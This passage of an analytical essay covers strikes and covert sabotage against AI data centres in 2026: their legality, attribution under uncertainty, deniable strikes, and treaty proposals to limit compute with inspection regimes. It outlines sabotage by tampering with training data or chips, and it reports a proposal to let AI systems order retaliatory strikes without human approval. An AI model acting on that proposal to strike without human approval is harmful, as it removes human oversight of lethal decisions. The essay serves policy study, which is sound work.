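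Shakirov's method works for a cloud provider because millions of customers notice when its services fail. It would work less well for a site that only trains AI models, where a long period without news could mean either that the chips were ruined or that nothing had happened.

The accounts of Sberbank's centre at Balakovo are also hard to reconcile. The Associated Press calls it the bank's data centre and AI hub, while the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as still under construction. If the centre was unfinished, the executive could have been right that operations were unaffected, even if the building was badly damaged.

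Some claims about the attacks cannot be checked. Russia's defence ministry announced a hit on the server rooms of a company called MKM Telecom without disclosing their location, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49 percent of its usual level after the Yandex strikes, and Zelensky said that social media had become less hateful, but others soon disputed any connection to the strikes.

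### When is a data centre a lawful target?

Under the Geneva Conventions, a data centre counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, sets out this test in the Armenian news report *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (mitk.am, 2026). He says there may be grounds for an attack if the attacker knows that the site stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools.

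It can be hard to tell whether a data centre is a lawful target, because one building often serves both soldiers and civilians. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar interviewed by The Intercept (2026), considers a data centre a lawful target if its use is solely or primarily military. Even then, the attacker has to take precautions and keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain.

Mehr News Agency's *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, an Iranian report, accepts these rules and concludes that Iran's strikes complied with them because the data centres supported American operations. Amazon does hold part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but that doesn't show that its Gulf data centres did military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though some contractors' data may have been at the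 damaged sites. The July attack is especially hard to defend because the cloud region it hit had been offline for three months and was probably contributing very little to anyone's military action.

The legality of Ukraine's strikes is also disputed. They were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, but Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, thinks they probably broke the law. Wanting to show that it can respond in kind doesn't help Ukraine's case, because the legal test depends on what a site is used for and what its loss would achieve. Russia says the Ukrainian centres processed intelligence and satellite images. If so, some of them could meet the first part of the test, but CNews cites only the defence ministry for this claim, and the attacks on them also cut off television and household internet.

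A preventive strike on a rival's AI project would be harder to justify than any attack on a working military data centre, because the attacker would be acting on what a model might do later, before it had contributed to any military action. The attacker could argue that the project's developer already supplies the rival's armed forces, as is increasingly common, but it would still have to show that the site it bombed was part of that work.

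## What changes when a strike cannot be verified?

Most of the strikes of 2026 were easy to recognise. But a state that wanted to slow a rival's AI project without starting a war would probably choose covert sabotage over a missile strike. It could tamper with the training data so that the finished model performs poorly, or make chips fail slightly more often than usual. Training runs also go wrong without sabotage, so the victim might never learn that it had been attacked.

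An *unverifiable strike* is an attack where the other side cannot establish who did it, whether it happened, or what effect it had. These unknowns affect bargaining in different ways. A threat can also be unverifiable, if a state would lose its weapon by showing that it has one. The table gives an example of each. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes the Stuxnet and 1998 cases, and *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the submarine case.

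| What is unknown | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether there was an attack | The Stuxnet computer worm made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year, while Iran suspected faulty parts, poor engineering or saboteurs at home |
| Who attacked | In 1998 the US Defense Department first blamed Iraq for break-ins to its networks, which turned out to be the work of three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel |
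| How much the attack destroyed | In October 2026 nobody outside Yandex knew whether its AI supercomputers had survived Ukraine's drones |
| Whether a state is able to attack | In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make them quieter |

### Was it an attack?

Suppose a training run has a 20 percent chance of failing by accident and a 5 percent chance of failing from sabotage. (These probabilities are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.) After a failure, the owner looks for a warning sign, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine. The sign appears in 80 percent of sabotage cases and 20 percent of accidents. In 1,000 runs, the owner can expect the following:

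| Cause of failure | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Accident | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Before looking for the sign, the owner should think there is a 20 percent chance that a failure was sabotage. Finding the sign should raise this estimate to 50 percent, and not finding it should lower it to about 6 percent. The estimate rises only to 50 percent because the sign is four times as common in sabotage as in accidents, but accidents are four times as common as sabotage overall, so the two ratios cancel out.

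An owner can make the same sign more informative by having fewer accidents. If the owner halves its accidents, the sign appears in 20 of them instead of 40, and the probability that the sign indicates sabotage rises to 67 percent. Reliable hardware and careful engineering therefore make sabotage easier to recognise, even if they don't keep saboteurs out.

The conclusion also depends on what the owner believed beforehand. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, an American developer might expect 15 percent of its runs to fail through sabotage. The same sign would then raise the probability of sabotage to 75 percent, and an ordinary accident could look like an act of war. Something similar happened in 1998, when the United States discovered the break-ins while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. They appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there.

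### Who did it?

Retaliation deters sabotage only if the saboteur expects the victim to blame the right state. Poor attribution weakens this threat, because if only half of all attacks are punished, the expected punishment is about half what it would be if every attack were. Baliga and colleagues find that poor attribution also makes each potential attacker's behaviour depend on that of the others.

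In one model, several states might attack one defender. At most one of them gets a chance to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and chooses whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliating adds *y* to the defender's payoff, but hitting an innocent state subtracts 1. The defender therefore retaliates against a state only if it thinks the probability that the state is guilty is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it has to be more than 75 percent sure.

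Under that standard of proof, the owner in the example would not retaliate after seeing the warning sign, because it would be only 50 percent sure. A single rival could raise its rate of sabotage from 5 to 15 percent before the sign justified a response.

Now suppose two rivals, C and D, each cause half of the sabotage. When the sign appears, the owner puts the probability of an accident at 50 percent and the probability of each rival's guilt at 25 percent. If C begins to sabotage four times as often, the owner's suspicion of C rises to 57 percent and its suspicion of D falls to 14 percent, although D has not changed its behaviour. D now has less reason to fear retaliation, so it attacks more often too. Baliga and colleagues prove that, in their model, an increase in one attacker's aggression never makes the others less aggressive and may lead some of them to attack more.

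A government that focuses its retaliation on its most likely enemies can make itself less safe. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always responded to a cyberattack by retaliating against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack without being punished.

D could also leave clues that point to C. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers will prefer to imitate aggressive states whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the victim will readily believe the clues. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures.

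#### When better evidence makes things worse

Governments spend heavily on identifying who is behind cyberattacks because they assume that better attribution improves deterrence. In the model, it only sometimes does. The table lists the changes that Baliga and colleagues examine, with an example of how each might apply to AI developers.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on attacks | Possible case for an AI developer |
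|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never more | Chips that fail less often by accident |
| Better detection of all attacks, with the culprits no harder to identify than before | Never more | Closer monitoring of every training run |
| Detecting more attacks whose author is certain | Never more | Finding tampering that only one state knows how to do |
| Missing an attack altogether, when the evidence was too weak to justify retaliating against its author | Never more | No longer picking up minor break-ins by amateurs that look like the work of a state |
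| Detecting more attacks whose author is hard to identify | Sometimes more | Logs that show tampering but point to the wrong state |
| More certainty about attacks that already bring retaliation | Sometimes more | Learning to recognise a piece of code found in some of a state's attacks |

A defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it cannot confidently attribute, because the unattributed attack casts doubt on its evidence against everyone else. If American investigators could not tell amateur hackers from Iraqi ones, they would hesitate to respond to a real Iraqi attack. The United States was not going to bomb the amateurs anyway, so its investigators would do better not to notice them.

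Baliga and colleagues show how better detection can backfire, using a hypothetical in which Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it was missing, but they look Saudi. Because an attack that looks Saudi might now be Israeli, Iran stops retaliating for such attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran then loses confidence in its evidence against Israel too. Before the improvement, Israel took 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia took 50 percent. Afterward, both attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

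Greater certainty about who is behind some attacks can encourage more of them, even when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. When a suspicious event lacks the snippet, they are more inclined to think it a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often. In this example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 percent.

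A defender can do better by committing in advance to retaliate more readily than it would want to after an attack. In the model, no attacker then attacks more often than before. But the defender shouldn't promise a tougher response to every kind of evidence. If the commitment works, attacks become rarer, so an ambiguous sign of attack is more likely to be a false alarm, and the best policy may be to respond to it less often than before. The defender should also direct its extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive.

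This advice needs care when the suspects have nuclear weapons. The model ends with retaliation, but a real suspect could strike back, and an innocent one would be especially likely to feel justified in doing so. Baliga and colleagues also find that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always improves deterrence, but they acknowledge leaving out some objections to using nuclear weapons against cyberattacks, such as the danger of normalizing nuclear first use.

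Their defender also knows the full list of suspects. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) studies an agent that cannot be sure it knows who else is nearby. Dam proves that an argument for striking first fails if it assumes nothing about these unseen agents and there is an even chance that one of them will act. The only exception is when the agent knows that every other choice would destroy it. A state that retaliated against a suspected saboteur would have to consider who else might be watching, and whether those observers would help it or its target.

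#### Settling with one suspect among several

Poor attribution makes a deal between two states vulnerable to outsiders. If the United States and China agreed to leave each other's data centres alone, Russia could sabotage an American training run and let China take the blame. The United States might then abandon the agreement even though China was keeping it.

China could also cheat more safely once Washington trusted it. Suppose the two rivals in the example are China and Russia, and the agreement reduces Chinese sabotage from 25 runs in 1,000 to 5 while Russian sabotage stays at 25. When the warning sign appears, the probability that China is responsible falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent. The drop reflects China's better behaviour, but it also means a Chinese saboteur would run little risk of punishment. A deal that relies on catching the culprit would therefore need better evidence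 to stay in force than the United States had before signing it.

### How much did it destroy?

Even when both sides know who attacked, they may disagree about how much compute survived. Suppose one state has 50 units of compute and its rival has 100. The first state attacks, leaving its rival with either 20 units or 80. The two outcomes are equally likely, and only the rival knows which occurred.

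If power is proportional to compute, each side's chance of winning a war is its share of the surviving compute. An attacker with 50 units has a 50/70, or 0.71, chance of winning if its rival has 20 units left, and a 50/130, or 0.38, chance if its rival has 80. As in earlier examples, fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1.

| | 20 units survive | 80 units survive |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance of winning | 0.71 | 0.38 |
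| Attacker's war payoff | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Rival's war payoff | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Largest share the rival will let the attacker have | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The attacker can safely demand 0.48, which its rival will accept in either case. Or it can demand 0.81 and risk more fighting. The earlier rule for two types of opponent gives the threshold for taking that risk:

0.2 / (0.33 + 0.2) = 0.38

The attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is badly damaged. This is above the 38 percent threshold, so it makes the tough demand, which is worth 0.55 to it on average. Half the time, its rival has 80 units left and refuses, so the fighting resumes.

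Before the strike, both states knew how much compute the other had, and both would have accepted any share for the attacker between 0.23 and 0.43. The strike raised the attacker's average chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.55, but it also left the attacker unsure how much compute its rival still had. A more predictable weapon would have been better for peace. If the attacker had known that the strike would leave its rival with between 45 and 55 units, its chance of winning would have been between 0.48 and 0.53. It would then have needed to be about 80 percent sure that its rival was at the lower end before risking the tough demand.

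#### Why neither side will tell the truth

A rival with only 20 units left has the usual motive to look strong, because its expected payoff is 0.19 if the attacker knows the truth and 0.52 if the attacker thinks it has 80 units.

A state that fears another strike may want the attacker to overestimate the damage. It could leave the wreckage in view, say nothing, and move its surviving chips to another site.

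A state with 80 units left could show them to the attacker, but this would also reveal where to aim next. Baliga and Sjöström (2023) mention a similar problem in *Long Wars*. In a civil war, a rebel group may have solid proof of its financial support but keep it secret, because the government could otherwise cut the money off. Compute has an advantage over money here, because its owner could perhaps prove that a minimum number of chips still worked, without revealing where they were, by completing a very large calculation in a set time. The calculation would not prove that the owner had no other chips.

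The attacker also has reasons to mislead. A government that has risked a war will want its citizens to believe that the strike succeeded, as attackers generally did in 2026. Its rival knows the truth, but the public claim makes the attacker's tough demand harder to drop. Once a president has announced that the enemy's AI programme has been destroyed, accepting a modest 0.48 looks like an admission of failure. An attacker that fears retaliation may instead play down the damage or say nothing.

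#### Fighting that teaches nothing

Fighting usually helps end a war by revealing who is stronger. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström model a war in which a weak opponent can "feign strength" by refusing poor offers, but is more likely to collapse than a strong one. Each month the opponent survives is therefore further evidence that it is strong. A side that starts out fairly confident that its opponent is weak may need a lot of this evidence before it offers terms a strong opponent would accept.

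Suppose a weak rival has a 20 percent chance of collapsing in each month of fighting and a strong one has a 5 percent chance. If the attacker initially thinks the two are equally likely, it will put the chance that the rival is weak at 41 percent after two months without a collapse and 37 percent after three. The second figure is just below the 38 percent threshold in the damage example, so an attacker that used that threshold throughout would now settle for the safe demand.

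Sabotage may provide no such evidence. If an attacker corrupts a rival's training runs and hears nothing, it can't tell whether the rival is collapsing, recovering or unaffected. The attacker's estimate stays at 50 percent and it keeps making the tough demand, so the fighting can last much longer, as in Fearon and Jin's model.

An attacker that cannot verify a cyberattack may learn over time whether it worked, either from sources such as spies or from the quality of the models its rival releases. Or it may take the dangerous option of switching to weapons whose effects it can see. Satellite images can show a collapsed server hall but not a corrupted model, so an attacker that doubts its cyberattack worked has a reason to follow it with a missile.

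### Weapons that a state cannot show

A state that wants to bargain by threatening sabotage has to convince its rival, before any attack, that it could carry out the threat. This may be impossible with the weapons that are hardest to detect.

A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a cyberattack that depends on a flaw in the enemy's software may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw. Green and Long call weapons of this second kind *clandestine capabilities*. A state that keeps such a weapon secret deters nobody with it. If the state announces the weapon without proof, its rival may think it is bluffing. If it demonstrates the weapon, it will probably lose it.

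Suppose that state A has found a flaw that lets it shut down the cooling in state B's data centres. A would win a war with probability 0.7 if it exploited the flaw and 0.4 if it didn't. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A's expected payoff from war is 0.6. But B doesn't know about the flaw, so it offers A only 0.3, and A does better by fighting. If A proves that the flaw exists, B repairs it, and A's expected payoff from war falls to 0.3. Both states would have preferred a deal giving A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war, but A can't show B why it should accept one without prompting B to repair the flaw.

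The problem is less severe for some weapons than others. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and if the adversary may struggle to counter it. In their earlier article they give Cold War examples of both choices:

- In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States kept the programme secret.
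- After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted the communications of Soviet air defences. It had other ways of listening, and changing the Soviet system would have been slow and expensive.

A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that it had effective stealth aircraft, but apparently fed it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, agrees that hiding and revealing are not strict alternatives. He adds that extreme secrecy also carries a military risk, because forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may find that it doesn't work when they need it.

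Partial proof may be enough to deter some attacks. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) model a defender who can't be sure who attacked it and who sends unreliable signals about its ability to retaliate. They find that these signals can still sometimes deter an attacker.

For AI projects, the weapons that are easiest to hide are probably also the easiest to counter. A developer can often repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, but it can't do much about a rival's accurate missiles for years, even if it knows about them. So threats of missile strikes are more convincing than threats of secret sabotage, but carrying them out is much more likely to start a war. This is a serious problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, whose supporters hope that states will rely mainly on milder forms of sabotage.

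### The case for deniable strikes

Uncertainty can also prevent a war. A government that doesn't know it has been attacked won't retaliate, and one that does know can choose not to retaliate without looking weak if its citizens are unaware of the attack. On this view, a state that feels it must stop a rival's AI project should do so as quietly as possible.

The best historical support comes from Israel's destruction of a Syrian nuclear reactor in September 2007. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, describes how Israel planned its silence as carefully as the raid. Psychologists who had studied President Bashar al-Assad for the Israeli military thought he might not retaliate if Israel left him a "zone of denial" by not claiming credit. Assad had built the reactor in secret, in breach of his obligations to the International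 Atomic Energy Agency, so he also had reason to avoid attention. *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (Heller, 2018) reports that the briefing before the mission included an instruction not to attribute the operation to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war.

The plan seems to have worked. Syria said that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped their munitions in empty desert. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations insisted that Israel had bombed nothing. Syria did not strike back, and in February 2008 the two countries began indirect peace talks mediated by Turkey. The talks lasted until December, when Syria and Turkey withdrew in protest at Israel's war in Gaza.

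But both governments could verify the Israeli strike on Syria. The Syrian news agency named Israel the next day, and Syria knew exactly what it had lost. Israel knew too, and saw by satellite that Syria was clearing the site. Only the public was in doubt. The case therefore shows the value of public silence when both governments know the facts, but it is little help in predicting what happens when one of them doesn't.

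It is also uncertain whether silence kept Syria from retaliating. Assad had stayed out of the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, which suggests he didn't want to fight Israel in any case. The American and Israeli news blackout ended after seven months, when the CIA published detailed evidence in April 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor*. Syria still didn't retaliate. Perhaps tempers had cooled by then, or perhaps Syria would never have retaliated anyway.

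A state could rarely keep a strike on a large data centre quiet. Satellite images and customer outages would reveal a missile strike within hours, and the owner of a lawful commercial site would have no violation to hide. A secret military project, or one that broke an agreement, would be more like the Syrian reactor.

Stuxnet is a better test of what happens when a state doesn't know it has been attacked. Iran mistook the damage for bad parts and bad engineering and did not retaliate, so the secrecy did delay any escalation. But Iran also had no reason to bargain. A government that blames its suppliers will look for new ones, and won't offer to limit its nuclear programme in return for an end to sabotage it doesn't know about. The attackers also couldn't control how long the secrecy lasted, because the worm spread to computers worldwide and European security researchers eventually worked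 out its target.

Deniable sabotage can delay a rival without starting a war, if nobody discovers it. It is much less useful for getting a concession, because the victim has to know what it must do to stop the sabotage. A state that wanted both might admit the attack privately but not publicly, which would give the victim a clear demand and let it accept quietly. The attacker would have to trust the victim not to publish the admission.

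### Which kind of ignorance does most harm?

In the damage example, the risk of renewed fighting depends on who knows what has survived.

| Who knows the damage | Attacker's share in a possible deal | Risk of renewed fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Both states | 0.61 to 0.81 if 20 units survive, 0.28 to 0.48 if 80 survive | None |
| Neither state | 0.45 to 0.65 | None |
| Only the state that was hit | Attacker demands 0.81 | 50% |

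The two sides can still reach a deal when neither knows how much damage a strike did, so the first days afterward, before the owner has finished counting its losses, may be a good time to negotiate. But the attacker's share would have to be modest for the deal to last. If the owner gave up a share of 0.55 and then found 80 units intact, it would rather go back to war, whereas it would keep to an agreement that gave the attacker 0.48 or less.

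A mediator might help even after the owner knows the truth, by proposing a share for the attacker between 0.45 and 0.48, which both states would accept whatever the damage. But if each side lost 0.05 by fighting instead of 0.1, no single share would be acceptable to both states whatever the damage, because the attacker would insist on at least 0.50 and an owner with 80 units would allow it no more than 0.43.

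Baliga and Sjöström's *Causes of War* explains why no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when a state's strength is hidden. A strong state has to receive a larger share than a weak one, and only some risk of war can stop the weak one from claiming the same share. If instead both sides know the balance of power and are unsure only how much the other dreads war, a mediator can propose a division in proportion to their strength, and both will accept it.

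The greatest obstacle to a settlement is probably that only the victim knows how much damage was done, which leaves the two sides unsure of the balance of power. A secret weapon causes a similar problem, except that the attacker has the hidden strength. Doubt about who attacked mainly weakens deterrence and makes an existing deal easier to break. If the victim doesn't know it was attacked, there may be no crisis to settle until somebody finds out. After a strike that both sides know about, a credible count of the surviving chips would help a settlement more than further proof of who destroyed the rest, provided the count didn't reveal the chips' location to the attacker.

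## Could a limit on compute be agreed, checked and kept?

For a settlement to last, the two states would have to agree on what each may build or train, besides counting existing chips. They would also have to let each other check, and know what will happen if one of them cheats. Of two detailed proposals, one would ban the most dangerous training outright, and the other would let both countries advance together at an agreed pace.

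### A ban on large training runs

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The main limit caps the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. The times in the table are calculated for chips running at their full theoretical speed, so real training would take longer.

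| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No restriction | Up to a week | Up to 7 seconds |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods | A week to two years | 7 seconds to 11 minutes |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years | More than 11 minutes |

Inspectors would have to watch what a large data centre runs, because it could be used to break the ban within minutes. A very small one would need years, so the draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to operate unmonitored. It requires anything larger to be in a monitored facility.

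Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. At first, they would need constant physical access to the chips to tell whether a site was training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring.

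Counting chips isn't enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computation. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to check. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could watch them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because people can develop new algorithms without large facilities that satellites could detect.

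A state that broke the rules would first face diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the other members could disrupt its project by other means, which is the same kind of threat that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on. But the draft makes it much clearer when they could act, because it treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

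Under these terms both states keep their chips and can continue selling the services of existing models. They give up only the chance to become dominant, so neither has to trust a rival that is about to do so. But a state that decides to cheat would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that decommissioning the chips and their supply chain might give other countries a decade or more to respond to a breach, but they chose the milder terms to keep the economic benefits of today's AI. They concede that neither government was ready to accept even these terms in 2025, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

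### Slowing down together

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a different bargain, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor, describes how it would work. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability that rises for both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they pause when the models are about as capable as the best human experts and use those models for safety research.

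China might agree partly because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States would make a large concession in return for safety. By 2040, its share of the world's AI compute would fall from about 72 percent to 35 percent, while China's would rise from about 10 percent to 20 percent.

The plan's designers estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They think a country that trained in secret on the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If 1.5 percent of each country's late 2025 stock stayed hidden, however, that would be about 185,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 26,000 in China, so Beijing would have more to fear from an incomplete count.

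The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it lacks procedures for making decisions. For example, someone would have to decide when to raise the ceiling, and the state that expected to gain more from stronger models would want to raise it sooner.

### Would anyone punish a breach?

Plan A relies on *mutually assured compute destruction*, which Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes and criticises. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and depend on American messages. If either state cheated, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the data centres. This is a two-way version of the escrow that Patell and Guest propose for American chips.

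Forethought's main concern is that compute keeps growing while the deal lasts. It would increase about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that ten times as much compute would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. If one state broke the deal, a jump to superintelligence that would take a year in 2030 might therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other state would have to notice the breach, decide what to do and destroy the data centres in that time.

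If the United States cheats, China might also choose not to carry out its threat. If it does carry it out, it will lose its own data centres in return, and the Americans may already have copied their new model to somewhere safe. Each country would still have some chips in storage, but in the old, unequal proportions, so China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild, and the plan would by then have made these a large part of the economy. Fear of retaliation, which discourages a nuclear first strike, would here discourage the victim from punishing a breach.

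Forethought suggests two remedies. The states could let highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, which would remove the hesitation, though a false alarm could then destroy both countries' data centres. Or they could stop building chips and data centres and allow slow progress in software instead. Software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and the resulting models might be harder to make safe. But the states could build more chips later if they needed to, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built.

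*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one Plan A author's view that a breakdown of the deal is a bigger risk than covert projects.

### What inspectors could check

Some checks need little new technology. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as they had access to the data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could see the buildings, internal messages, code and records of computer use.

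The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install special-purpose monitoring devices and build a jointly verified data centre that could analyse confidential records without revealing them.

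Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's designers themselves consider much of the essential work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, unstarted or behind schedule. He adds that the two states would still have to trust each other's first chip declaration, the monitoring hardware, and the inspectors, who might also be spies.

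### When openness helps an attacker

Better inspection doesn't always make an agreement easier to reach. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because revealing enough to prove compliance may also make a state easier to attack. If its rival needs more openness than the state can safely allow, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would gain from one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists this trade-off among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

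A list of data-centre locations could create this problem. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so B's war payoff is 0.3. If B gives A the list, A knows where to aim, and its chance of winning rises to 75 percent. B's war payoff falls to 0.15, and the most A can demand in later bargaining rises from 0.7 to 0.85. B should hand over the list only if the agreement is worth more to it than this loss of bargaining power.

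A full declaration would reveal little about the largest sites, which are already visible, but much more about small sites and hidden reserves. The MIRI draft covers everything above 16 H100-equivalents, far below the 10,000 or so that intelligence services can probably find, so the declaration would include most of what a state had dispersed to survive an attack. Moving those chips into a few monitored facilities would also make them easier to destroy. The Emirates plans to spread out its data centres, though an inspector would want them concentrated.

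Inspectors inside AI companies would create a different risk, because they might learn algorithms that their own country could copy without attacking anyone.

States could limit the danger by exchanging lists simultaneously, starting with sites that are already visible, or letting a neutral body keep the addresses and report only totals. But a state could cheat more easily if its rival saw only totals and couldn't choose which sites to inspect. Plan A instead deliberately leaves both countries' data centres open to attack. This arrangement is stable only while both remain equally exposed. If one state secretly found a way to defend its data centres, it could threaten the other's without fear of losing its own.

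### How long would an agreement last?

An agreement that both states accept at first may later become too expensive to monitor. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), studies a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The key quantity is the *response window*, the time a country has to act between a rival's secret breach of the agreement and the point when that breach becomes decisive.

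If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Its progress would slow because about 81 percent of it initially comes from the leader's ideas, and there would be less left to copy as the gap closed. If both countries paused, the gap would stay the same, but their stocks of chips would keep growing. Gan assumes that they double every six months. A follower that started cheating later would have more compute, so its catch-up time would fall to 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.74 months after two years.

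The two countries then play a game with four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
3. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it within the response window.
4. If they do, the honest country can restart its own programme, and the result is a race.

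In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. If one country cheats and its rival doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs don't yet include the cost of monitoring.

A cheat that expects to be caught in time with probability *P* can expect 3.2 − 2.2*P*. This is no better than the 2.5 from pausing once *P* reaches about 32 percent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss two breaches in three. If *m* is the average number of discoveries per month that the monitoring would produce and *w* is the response window in months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Deterrence therefore requires

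*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

A shorter window requires more monitoring. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so both will accept it only if

*m* ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.056

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Each country's payoff after paying for it | Can the agreement continue? |
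|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation is possible only until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. That date depends heavily on the terms. By month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both would rather race.

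| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Each response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

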